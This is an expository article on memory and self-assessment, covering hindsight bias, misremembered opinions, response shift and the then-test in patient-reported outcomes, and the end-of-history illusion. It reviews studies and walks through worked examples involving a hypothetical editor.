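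Both analyses also found larger effects with almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Studies that use such questions may therefore exaggerate how far people misremember their opinions about real events. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the situation.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have produced conflicting results, so the effect of reading an outcome in a short story about strangers is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues (2021), who tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect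 of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Neither replication asked people to recall a judgment they had actually made, so the two provide little evidence about the kind of error in the Nixon study.

### How the memory changes

Fischhoff and Beyth explained their result by anchoring, in which people start from a convenient value and adjust it too little. A person who wants to remember an old estimate may try to return to her earlier state of mind and judge the event again. She cannot fully set aside what she has learned since, so her answer lands between her original estimate and her present one. Or she may start from her present estimate and lower it until it feels right. If she originally said 30% and the event now seems 80% likely, she might stop at 50%.

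Misremembering a past forecast can also affect later decisions. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine someone who was unprepared for an event she had given a 30% chance, and who remembers having given it 50%. She resolves to prepare for anything she thinks is 50% likely, so she will be unprepared again when another event she thinks is 30% likely happens. Had she remembered correctly, she might have learned that her information was poor and that she should expect more surprises.

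Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer give a more detailed account of how someone can misremember which of two options she chose. They call it RAFT, short for "reconstruction after feedback with take the best". They assume that a person who can't retrieve her original choice makes the choice again, and tries to recall what she knew at the time to do it. They also assume that the outcome has since changed some of that knowledge, mainly by filling gaps in it.

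The person chooses using a rule called "take the best". She checks whether the cue she trusts most favours one option. If it does, she chooses that option and ignores the other cues. If it does not, she moves on to the next cue. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, illustrate this with a German colleague, Peter, who bet before the 2000 American presidential election that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush. After Bush won, Peter remembered having bet on Bush. The table shows what he might have known about each candidate, with the cue he trusted most at the top.

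| Cue | Before the result: Gore / Bush | After the result: Gore / Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Promises better economic prosperity | unknown / unknown | unknown / unknown |
| Has charisma | no / unknown | no / yes |
| Is a president seeking re-election | no / no | no / no |
| Belongs to the party in power | yes / no | yes / no |
| **Choice** | **Gore** | **Bush** |

Before the election, Peter could not use the first cue. The second, charisma, did not help either, because he knew that people considered Gore dull but had no opinion of Bush's charisma. The third didn't separate the candidates, and the fourth favoured Gore, so he bet on Gore. Bush's victory then led Peter to suppose that Bush must have charisma. When he tried to work out how he had bet, he stopped at charisma because it now favoured Bush, and concluded that he had bet on Bush. He reasoned in the same way both times, and only his belief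 about Bush's charisma had changed.

Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) report in *Hindsight Bias* that the model accounted for 75% of the cases in which people's recalled choices had shifted towards the outcome or away from it. Helping people recall their earlier knowledge also reduced the bias, as the model implies. The model also implies that experience might protect people, because the outcome has fewer gaps to fill when someone knows more. In computer simulations by Hertwig and colleagues, more complete knowledge led to less bias, and even false knowledge could help. Evidence from experts is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Roese and Vohs report that a later analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between bias and expertise.

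Blank and Nestler's *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias* compares RAFT with two other models, one of which attributes the bias to the causal explanations people construct for an outcome. That model fits a finding, discussed by Roese and Vohs, that a surprising outcome can produce a strong hindsight bias, but only once people have thought of a satisfying explanation for it.

### A by-product of learning

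On the RAFT account, Peter's memory failed because he had learned something, or thought he had. Hoffrage and colleagues therefore regard hindsight bias as a by-product of a useful process. People need up-to-date knowledge far more often than they need an exact memory of their old beliefs, and those who revise their knowledge after each outcome will usually make better predictions.

Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, found more direct evidence that learning and misremembering go together. Suppose a man guesses the populations of several countries and then learns the true figures for some others. He now has a better idea of how large countries tend to be, so his guesses about new countries should improve. In their experiments, learning about other items in the same domain did improve people's estimates of new ones. It also made people remember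 their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, although they had never learned the correct answers to those questions.

This defence is convincing for daily life, where the present estimate is usually the one that matters, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use memory as a baseline. The man in the example has improved, but he remembers having been nearly as good all along, so he will underestimate how much he has learned. Similarly, after a year of good suggestions, the editor might remember always having known that a certain kind of opening is weak, even though she learned it in March.

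### Remembering old opinions

A change of opinion can alter people's memory of what they used to think, much as learning an outcome can alter their memory of what they predicted. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later, the students wrote essays against their own position. Some then gave their current opinion, while others tried to recall their original one. Students who felt they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards the position it defended. The recalled opinions shifted the same way, and were closer to the other group's current opinions than to what the students recalling them had originally said.

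George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) surveyed high-school students about a range of issues, including busing children between districts to integrate schools. Days later, students with similar views on busing met in small groups, where a well-prepared confederate argued for the other side and moved their opinions considerably. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check them. Students who had not joined a discussion recalled their answers quite accurately. Those who had changed their minds remembered opinions close to their new ones and generally did not think the discussion had changed their position. On average, students in this group who had originally favoured busing remembered having opposed it.

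Students in the comparison group, whose opinions had stayed the same, recalled them accurately, so a few days' forgetting could not account for the errors made by students whose opinions had changed. People's memory of their past opinions is therefore least reliable when there is a change to detect.

Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams (2018) asked participants how effective they thought spanking was as discipline, and in a later session had them read a one-sided text that either supported or opposed their view. Those who read an opposing text were more likely to change their beliefs. When they tried to recall their initial beliefs, their answers leaned towards their current ones. The bias was unrelated to how participants processed and understood the text, so careless reading could not explain it.

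These experiments covered days or weeks, but the political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) used surveys in which Americans had stated their positions on several political issues in 1973 and again in 1982. When asked in 1982 to recall their earlier positions, they gave answers closer to their current views than to what they had said in 1973. Nobody had tried to persuade them as part of the study, so people apparently make this error even when their views change in the course of ordinary life.

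In the Swedish polling experiments, people who accepted a false record of their opinions shifted their present views to match it. In the studies in this section, a change in present views altered what people remembered of their past views. In both cases, what people believe they used to think agrees with what they think now, so they have no discrepancy to notice.

### Theories of stability and change

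Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people infer what they used to be like by starting from how they are now, which is easier to observe, and judging whether they are likely to have changed. They base that judgment on an implicit theory, a belief about how such things usually develop that they may never have put into words. This can explain why people imagine changes as well as why they miss them, because they expect some things to change and others to stay the same. Most people think that training improves skills, for example, so after a course they assume that they used to be worse.

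A simple formula shows what this does to a comparison. Suppose that someone judges her present state correctly, and that her memory mixes a true record of the past with a reconstruction from the present. If *w* is the weight of the true record, between 0 and 1, then

remembered past = *w* × actual past + (1 − *w*) × (present − assumed change)

Subtracting this from the present gives

perceived change = *w* × true change + (1 − *w*) × assumed change

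She perceives the actual change if *w* is 1, and only the change she already assumed if *w* is 0. Suppose the editor's ability has fallen by 10 points and *w* is 0.3. If she assumes that her judgment is stable, she will perceive a loss of 3 points. If she assumes that a year's practice improved it by 5 points, she will perceive a gain of half a point.

*Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (Conway and Ross, 1984) provides the best-known evidence that people can invent an improvement. University students who had signed up for a study-skills course first rated their own skills. The researchers then randomly assigned them to take the course or stay on a waiting list. About three weeks later, they asked both groups to recall their original ratings as exactly as possible. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list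 showed no such bias.

The course did not improve the students' grades. But students who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list, expected better exam results, and later remembered their grades for that term as better than they were. In the formula, the true change was close to zero, and most of the perceived change came from the students' belief that such courses work.

Some of the students may also have learned what good study habits are and come to see their old ones as worse than they had thought. This would justify a lower rating if the researchers had asked them to rate their earlier skills afresh, as in a method called the then-test. But the researchers asked what the students had said at the time, and the students answered incorrectly.

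Ross's theory also offers one explanation for why the gains Bowman's college students reported were almost unrelated to their measured gains. Nearly everyone believes that a year at college develops the mind, so students could report growth by applying that belief to themselves. The theory also applies to decline. Cathy McFarland, Ross and Andrew Giltrow (1992) found that when older adults believed a quality fades with age, they remembered having had more of it when they were younger than adults of that younger age reported having. An editor who has read that AI makes people mentally lazy may similarly remember being sharper before she used it, whether or not she was.

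### What helps

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might help. Consistent with this, Hoffrage and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they had help recalling what they had known.

To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs recommend that people consider how things could have turned out differently. In one study they describe, clinicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. The exercise works best with two or three alternatives. People who have to think of ten find it difficult, and may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could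 have happened, which makes the bias worse.

Such techniques may not work well in general. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, report smaller effects than other studies. That average may combine useful methods with useless ones, so the recommended exercise may still help, but it can't be relied on to restore an old opinion accurately. The exercise is also harder to apply to attitudes. A person can imagine a different election result fairly easily, but someone who has changed her mind about spanking would have to recover an argument that no longer persuades her.

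Making an explicit prediction does little to stop people from misremembering what they thought unless they keep a record they can check, which is why forecasters keep logs. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had never estimated the chances of the Nixon events what they would have said beforehand. These students overestimated about as often as those who were trying to recall estimates they had written down.

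A record corrects only the memory distortion. The editor who finds "40%" in her notes can no longer believe that she said 60%, but she may still feel that the novel's success was inevitable, or that she had privately been more hopeful than she wrote. Both are harder to believe if she also noted her reasons at the time, including what would have changed her mind. For her editing, she can keep the marked-up manuscript along with the reason for each cut. If she writes only that her judgment was "8 out of 10", a year later she will have to remember what she meant by an 8.

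## What happens when a person's standard of judgment changes?

A record of an old self-rating helps only if the person still means the same thing by the numbers. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient who rates his chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. He then has renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, which is far worse than anything he had imagined. He now rates his back pain 3, though it hurts as much as before.

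A rating can also stay the same when a person's condition changes. Suppose the patient rates pain as a fraction of the worst he can imagine, so that 5 means half as bad. If his rating of the same pain fell from 5 to 3, the worst pain he can imagine must have grown by two-thirds. If his back pain later grew by two-thirds as well, he would rate it 5 again, and his records would show the same number for a much worse pain.

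When a person's standards, priorities or concepts change, the meaning of their self-ratings can change too. Researchers call this response shift, and it makes the editor's notes hard to interpret. If she rates her judgment 8 out of 10 two years running, it may have stayed the same, improved while she came to expect more of a good editor, or worsened while she came to expect less.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

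The organizational researchers Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in 1976. They were writing about workplace improvement programmes, which evaluators usually judged by comparing employees' answers to the same questions before and afterwards. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reproduces the 1976 definitions. Alpha change is a change in the level of something while the scale and the person's idea of what it measures stay constant. In beta change, the person has also recalibrated part of the scale, so the same number stands for a different level. In gamma change, the person has redefined the thing they are rating.

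The editor shows alpha change if she catches more faults than last year and raises her rating from 7 to 8, with the numbers still meaning what they always meant to her. She shows beta change if, after a year beside a brilliant colleague, she gives a 6 to work she would once have given an 8. Gamma change would be more drastic. She might have thought of editorial judgment last year as spotting faults, but now think of it as understanding what a writer is trying to do. She would then learn very little by subtracting one rating from the other, because they measure different things.

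These changes are easier to define than to detect. Golembiewski and his colleagues compared how people's answers to different questions correlated before and after a programme. If the pattern had changed, people had probably come to understand the questions differently. But in 1980 Golembiewski and Billingsley admitted that they still could not say what would count as beta change under this procedure. Schmitt and colleagues tried three later methods on data from 110 students, who evaluated their psychology instructor early in the term and again just before or after their first exam. Two of the methods led to reasonably similar conclusions, but the third led to rather different ones.

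### The then-test

*A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes how the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues came across the problem while evaluating an Air Force workshop on communication. The workshop was supposed to make people less dogmatic, but participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than before. In interviews, they explained that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start. Howard's team therefore began asking people, after a programme ended, to rate again how they had been before it. This second rating is called a retrospective pretest, or then-test.

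Suppose a trainee rates her interviewing skill 6 out of 10 before a course and 6 again after it. Looking back, she thinks her first rating was much too generous and lowers it to 3.

| Subtraction | Result | What it is meant to measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After − before | 6 − 6 = 0 | Change in skill | A 6 meant the same thing both times |
| After − then | 6 − 3 = 3 | Change in skill, by her present standard | She remembers accurately how she used to work |
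| Then − before | 3 − 6 = −3 | Effect of her changed standard on her old rating | Only her standard has changed her view of the past |

The three results always fit together:

after − before = (after − then) + (then − before)

In this case, the equation is 0 = 3 + (−3). On this reading, her skill rose by three points, but her ratings didn't change because her standard rose just as much.

But this result holds only if the 3 is accurate. Suppose her old skill would deserve a 5 by her present standard, but she gives it a 3 because she expects a course to make a difference. Her real gain is then one point, and her higher standard accounts for only one point of the drop in her old rating. The other two points are an error, which inflates both the apparent gain and the apparent shift in her standard. Nobody could detect the error from the ratings alone, because they are 6, 6 and 3 either way.

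Howard's team ran four more studies. In the first, they repeated the dogmatism workshop with two groups. One group rated their own dogmatism before and after the workshop, and showed no change. The other group gave both ratings afterwards, and 71% reported having become less dogmatic. The groups' final ratings did not differ significantly, so the disagreement was about how dogmatic people had been before the workshop. To find out which initial rating was more accurate, the researchers needed a measure that did not depend on self-ratings.

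In the next study, the researchers recruited women who had scored as highly feminine on a questionnaire about sex roles, and randomly assigned some to groups meant to develop skills stereotyped as masculine. They also scored the women's spoken responses to eight taped situations before and after the training. Changes in these scores correlated more closely with gains calculated from the then-test than with gains calculated from the original ratings. Only the women who received the training showed a response shift.

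The last study followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills. Each student interviewed a volunteer client for half an hour before the course and again after it, and judges rated the interviews. The judges' ratings showed an improvement, as did the then-test, but comparing the students' original self-ratings with their later ones showed no overall effect. Howard's team also asked the students to recall their original ratings, and on average they did so almost perfectly. Forgetting therefore could not explain the difference. The students remembered their original ratings but now thought they had been wrong.

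### Does the then-test trade one error for another?

These results are good evidence that an original rating can be the less accurate one, especially when people are learning a skill. In the words of *Retrospective Pretest*, an article on evaluating professional training, trainees "did not know what they did not know". The students who lowered their opinion of their own logic after Kruger and Dunning's lesson were probably in the same position. But Howard's team advised caution in comparing self-reported gains with measured ones, because scores for change can be unreliable.

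The main objection to the then-test is that it corrects for a shifted standard by relying on fallible memory. Sébille, Lix and colleagues note in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (2021) that it assumes people can recall how well they used to function. The helping-skills students remembered their old ratings, but a number is much easier to remember than how one handled a client four months ago.

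People who can't remember how skilled they were before a course may rely on the belief that courses work, as Conway and Ross's study-skills students apparently did. When a course does work, this belief will make their answers look accurate. The correlations in the study of women's skills are harder to explain this way. A general belief in the training could have led trained women to report more improvement than untrained women, but none of them could have used it to judge how much she in particular had improved.

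How researchers ask can also affect the answer. Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest* warns that participants may want to show that they learned something, to make the people running the workshop look good. If the questions about "then" and "now" are next to each other, a participant can report progress by rating "then" lower. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) found that this layout gave the most biased estimates of a programme's effect. Taking a pretest can matter too. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989) describes a study of 37 hospital employees in which rating themselves before a training course clearly influenced how they later rated both their present and past selves.

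Retrospective ratings can change even without training. On most of Schmitt and colleagues' scales, students looking back rated the first week of their psychology course more highly than they had rated the course early in the term. It made no difference whether they had just taken the exam. Their standards may have fallen, or they may have remembered the first week as better than it was.

The then-test can also miss a decline, because it applies the person's current standard to both the past and the present. This is an advantage after a good course. But if the editor has stopped noticing a certain kind of weak phrase, neither of her ratings will reflect the problem.

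Clearer scales can make shifts smaller. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* reports a smaller shift when the researchers explained in words what the points on a scale meant, and when people rated their knowledge. In that study too, the then-test agreed better with an objective measure of change. The editor would find her old notes easier to interpret if she had written that an 8 meant missing no more than two errors in a chapter.

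### Stable ratings during serious illness

Some patients with life-threatening diseases report that their quality of life is stable or even improving, which surprises people who expect it to fall as the patients' health does. In 1999 the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed that response shift could explain such ratings, and described three ways it could happen. One, recalibration, is a change in a person's internal standard, as happened to the man with the kidney stone, and corresponds to beta change. Another, reconceptualization, is a redefinition of what the person is rating, and corresponds to gamma change. For example, someone who used to think of exhaustion as physical may count it as part of their mental health after a depression.

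Reprioritization is a change in how much the parts of a whole matter to a person. Suppose a woman's quality of life depends on her physical ability and her relationships, and she rates both 8 before a car crash. Afterwards she rates her physical ability 4 and her relationships 9. If the two still matter equally to her, her overall quality of life has fallen from 8 to 6.5. If relationships now matter four times as much, it is still 8. Patients give such weights directly in a questionnaire called the SEIQoL. They name the five areas of life most relevant to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among the five by importance.

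Patients describe changes like these in interviews. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 interview-based studies. In one, 54% of patients who had received a stem cell transplant had changed their idea of what a good quality of life was, and some called theirs good "considering what they'd been through". In addition, 57% said their priorities had changed, with work, money and a tidy home mattering less and family and friends mattering more. In another study, men treated for prostate cancer readily reported sexual, urinary and bowel problems when interviewers asked about them. But the men had left these problems out when rating their general health, because they did not think of them as part of health.

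Patients' standards do not always adjust to their health. A study of people on dialysis found that they at first redefined a good life as one that included the treatment. As their health declined, their priorities narrowed to things like family support and not being a burden. When they could no longer live by even those priorities, some decided to stop dialysis and die. If their standards had kept adjusting to their health, they would have had no reason to stop.

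These accounts make it plausible that people's standards and priorities change, but they are weak evidence of how much. Many of the patients struggled to say whether their idea of quality of life had changed. Ten of the 14 studies also acknowledged other possible explanations, such as faulty memory.

### How large are the shifts?

*The clinical significance of adaptation to changing health* (Schwartz, Bode and colleagues, 2006) combined results from 19 studies of patients, nearly all of which had used the then-test. It expressed the shifts in standard deviations and averaged them twice, once ignoring direction and once keeping it. In the average that keeps direction, a positive figure means patients looked back on their earlier state as better than they had rated it at the time.

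| What patients rated | Average size, ignoring direction | Average with direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Overall quality of life | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Physical limits on daily roles | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Psychological well-being | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pain | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The shifts were small and, except for fatigue, almost cancelled out. Some groups of patients thought they had originally rated themselves too high, and others too low. Doctors therefore cannot correct patients' ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The first column also needs caution, because random errors in either direction would produce an average above zero even if no patient's standard had changed.

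Whether researchers find a response shift depends heavily on the method they use. In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2024), Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues analysed 171 studies and estimated that about one in five tests for response shift finds one. The choice of method accounted for almost half of the variation in detection that they could explain. Patients' age, sex and medical condition did not help explain the variation.

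Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, examined how often allowing for a shift altered a study's conclusions. Allowing for a shift changed the size or statistical significance of a result, or a decision based on it, in 41% of the 502 results they could check. In a study of 356 adolescents, for example, an apparent decline in mood and emotions became an improvement. But a decision, such as whether a treatment was worth its cost, changed in only 2% of the results, partly because few studies examined decisions.

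Most of this evidence again came from the then-test, where adjustment altered 47% of results. The figure was only 9% for structural equation models, which detect shifts in the pattern of patients' answers and don't rely on memory. The methods were applied to different studies, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference gives some reason to suspect that part of what the then-test detects is faulty memory.

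### Measurement error or adaptation?

In 2010 Peter Ubel, Yvette Peeters and Dylan Smith argued that researchers should abandon the term "response shift" because it lumps together measurement errors and real causes of a better life. They illustrated this with two invented patients. A woman with a leg wound lowers her pain rating after having kidney stones, though the wound hurts as much as ever, so the lower rating is misleading. A man paralysed in an accident gradually raises his rating of his quality of life because he now focuses on what he can still do and has found meaning in spirituality. His rating may be high because his life is good. Ubel and his colleagues wanted to call the first case scale recalibration and the second adaptation.

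Sprangers and Schwartz replied that they did not doubt the man's happiness. They accepted his high rating but saw a problem in comparing it with his earlier one, because spirituality had played no part in the first rating and an important part in the second. They also thought that recalibration and real improvement could occur together. For example, a man who is anxious about radiotherapy may meet patients much worse off than he is, feel better as a result, and also start using the scale differently. Reeve (2010), in *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, saw no advantage in dropping a well-known term, but welcomed the chance to clarify its meaning.

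The case of the woman in the car crash supports both sides. Her life now rates 6.5 by her old priorities and 8 by her new ones. If her doctor wants to know whether she finds her life worth living, 8 is the better answer, and correcting it would be condescending. But a hospital that compared treatments using only her overall rating would miss that she had lost half her physical ability. Ubel's distinction therefore seems worth keeping, whatever researchers call the two things.

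Vanier and colleagues were the definitions team in an international group of 26 researchers formed in 2019 to bring order to the field. They define response shift as occurring when change in what a questionnaire is meant to measure does not fully explain the change in people's scores. Suppose two patients' pain has changed by the same amount, but one of them has since had a kidney stone. If knowing about the kidney stone helps predict how their ratings changed, there may be a response shift. Recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization are now treated as possible causes of the mismatch rather than as part of the definition.

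This definition keeps the term while accepting much of Ubel's distinction. If adaptation has improved the paralysed man's life, his higher rating is accurate. Adaptation causes response shift only to the extent that it changes his answers without a matching change in his life. Researchers therefore have to know how much his life has really changed, but their main evidence is his own ratings. Vanier and colleagues acknowledge that their definition seems to conflict with what disabled people say when they report that living with a disability changes what quality of life means. Not everyone has adopted the definition, and Schick-Makaroff and colleagues still used the 1999 one in their review.

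The editor has an advantage over these patients, because someone else can count the errors she missed in each year's manuscripts. This count would measure part of her judgment without depending on what she means by an 8. The count would help less if she had come to care more about preserving a writer's voice than about removing every fault, since there may be no neutral standard for deciding which priority is better.

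## Why do people expect to change so little in future?

An editor who doubts that her judgment will change has little reason to keep a record of it. Such doubts seem common. When researchers ask about personality, values or tastes, people tend to expect less change in future than they remember from the past. Psychologists call this the end-of-history illusion. The name implies that people are wrong to expect so little change, but that is still in dispute.

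### Ten years back and ten years ahead

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) named the pattern in *The End of History Illusion*, after studying more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Most came from the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% of those were women. "Reporters" looked back ten years and "predictors" looked ahead ten years. The researchers compared predictors of each age with reporters ten years older, so that an 18-year-old's prediction and a 28-year-old's memory covered the same decade of life.

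In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. They then filled it in again, either as they would have done ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers measured how far the two sets of answers differed, ignoring the direction. Those looking ahead expected less change than those looking back remembered, and the gap was about the same at every age. In a second study, 2,717 people rated how important they found ten values, such as success and security, and the pattern was the same. In that study the gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50.

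The third study covered things that people should remember more reliably than how extraverted they used to be. In it, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. Some then reported whether each had been different ten years ago, while others predicted whether each would be different ten years from now. Again, the predictors expected fewer changes than the reporters remembered.

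In the last study, some of the 170 participants said how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and offered $129 on average. Others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago play in the coming week, and offered $80 on average. Quoidbach and his colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" illusion*, doubted that the comparison was fair. People looking back might have disliked the band's later albums or already seen it many times, while people looking ahead couldn't know whether the same would happen with their current favourite.

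### Is the memory wrong, or the prediction?

A gap between memories and predictions doesn't show which of them is wrong. People looking back could have exaggerated how much they had changed, as people do when they expect a course to have improved them. To test this, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. They calculated how well each pair of measurements agreed, with 1 meaning no change.

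| Pair of measurements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Actual personality, about ten years apart (American survey) | 0.52 |
| Present and recalled personality (reporters) | 0.51 |
| Present and predicted personality (predictors) | 0.65 |

People remembered about as much change as had actually occurred, but they predicted less. The researchers took this as evidence that at least part of the error was in the predictions.

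But matching totals do not show that any individual remembered correctly. Suppose that Anna has become much more outgoing but remembers no change, while Ben has stayed the same but remembers changing as much as Anna did. The total remembered change is exactly right, although both of them are wrong. The 0.52 and the 0.51 also came from different people in different countries, who answered different questionnaires. The Americans gave their two ratings a decade apart, so passing moods and careless answers could have lowered the agreement between the ratings, whereas the French participants gave both of theirs in one sitting.

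### When "no change" is the best guess

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic objection, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. A man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. He expects to change by 15 points over the next decade but has no idea in which direction, so he might end up at 35 or 65. If a researcher asks for his future score, his best guess is the average, 50. He seems to have predicted no change, although he expects to change.

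In general, if "average" means the average over everything that might happen,

|average future score − present score| ≤ average of |future score − present score|

Predictors who gave their best guess were reporting the left side, which is 0 in the example. Reporters already knew which way they had changed, so their answers matched the right side, which is 15. A gap between the two groups would therefore appear even if everyone remembered perfectly and predicted as well as possible.

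The same problem affects the study of preferences. Suppose a woman thinks each of her five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. "The same" is the best answer to every question, so she predicts no changes, but on average two of the five will change. People answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories. On the full scale, which let people express some doubt, the effect was still statistically significant but only about a third as large (0.06 instead of 0.19).

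One of the follow-up studies avoids this objection. The researchers asked 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or how much they would change over the next ten. Someone can answer "a lot" without knowing how they will change. People looking ahead still predicted less change than people looking back reported. The science writer David Berreby considered this the only study in the paper that compared like with like. However, the study did not measure actual change, so people may have overestimated how much they had changed in the past rather than underestimated how much they would change in future.

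### Following the same people

A better test is to ask people for a prediction and later compare it with what happened. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used data on 2,390 Americans who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions, about nine years apart. On the second occasion, they also rated their life ten years earlier and the life they expected in ten years. Average satisfaction barely changed across the three occasions, from 7.91 to 7.98 to 7.94, but people's average rating was 7.45 for the past and 8.20 for the future. Those under 60 typically expected too much improvement, and those over 60 too much decline. Harris and Busseri also compared the amount of change each person expected with the amount they experienced. About 38% were accurate, 26% had expected too much change and 36% too little. Harris and Busseri concluded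 that the illusion did not describe most people.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson disagreed. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), they argued that a stable average can hide a great deal of individual change, just as the average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper stays much the same while each one goes up and down. They made the point with three imaginary people, much like these:

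| Person | Satisfaction now | Expected in ten years | Actual in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| **Average** | **6** | **7** | **6** |

Each person expected to move by one point and actually moved by at least two, even though the averages suggest that people expected a change that never came. When Quoidbach and his colleagues reanalysed the survey by comparing the size of each person's expected and actual changes, ignoring direction, they found that people had underestimated how much their satisfaction would change.

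Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that they had looked at individuals too. They confirmed that people expected their satisfaction to change by 0.82 points on average, and that it changed by 0.97. They thought the disagreement came from two other choices. One was whether to ignore the direction of change. B and C expected too little change, but they also expected too much improvement, and the direction matters. The other was whether to average the errors or count the people who made them. People expected too little change on average, but only 36% of them made that mistake.

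So both sides' figures are correct. The evidence for an illusion is still weak, because the difference is only 0.15 points on an 11-point scale and Ellenberg's objection applies here too. Most of the people who expected too little change had expected none, which is a sensible answer if they didn't know whether life would get better or worse.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured all three kinds of change in personality and values. It followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The second group also took a ten-question general-knowledge quiz each time, which measured an ability without relying on self-ratings. Ignoring direction, people on average both predicted and remembered less change than occurred. The difference between predicted and remembered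 change, which the 2013 studies relied on, was much smaller than either error.

Some of that apparent change was probably noise. When people answered the five-item personality questionnaire twice in two weeks, their answers correlated at only about 0.80, though their personalities can hardly have changed much. Researchers who compare ratings from two dates count such fluctuations as actual change. A ten-item questionnaire was more consistent, at 0.92, and it was the only measure that did not show the general pattern.

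When the direction of change is taken into account, the students predicted more improvement than they achieved. In the first group, those whose personality ratings fell had predicted an average rise of 3.6 points, but their ratings fell by 12.3. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a rise of 7.7 and gained 13.1. Sorting people by a noisy measure of change exaggerates both errors. But on most measures about as many students declined as improved, and few had predicted a decline. Students who did worse on the quiz the second time also made larger errors in predicting their scores.

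### Possible explanations

Quoidbach and colleagues suggested, but did not test, two reasons why people might underestimate future change. Most people like who they are and think they know themselves well, so they may dislike the idea of changing. People may also find it hard to imagine how they will change, and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

Differences between cultures suggest that part of the gap between remembered and expected change comes from how people see the past. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, gave the personality questionnaire to 76 students in Britain and 99 Chinese students in Macau. The British students remembered an average change of 1.75 points per item over ten years and expected only 1.05. The Chinese students remembered 1.20 and expected 1.17. The two groups therefore differed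 mainly in how much change they remembered. In later studies, British students felt further from their past selves than Chinese students did, and people who felt further away reported more change. But this sense of distance accounted for only a small part of the British gap, and a measure of how favourably people saw themselves did not explain the cultural difference.

Americans also seem more prone to the illusion than Japanese people, according to *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021). Haas and Omura, who made that comparison, found in *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens* that 794 Japanese participants looked back on their lives more favourably than 815 Americans did. If Americans remember their past selves as worse than they were, they will overestimate how much they have improved. None of these cultural comparisons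 followed people over time, so they can't show whose memories were accurate.

People also apply shared beliefs about ageing to their own future, much as they use theories of change to reconstruct their past. For *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek asked 140 students, aged 25 on average, either how they had changed over the last ten years or how they would change over the next ten. Those looking back thought they had become more open and outgoing. Those looking ahead expected to become calmer and more dependable, and they expected a larger gain in dependability (1.06 points on a seven-point scale) than the other group remembered (0.24). These students expected to keep developing, in the ways people associate with growing up.

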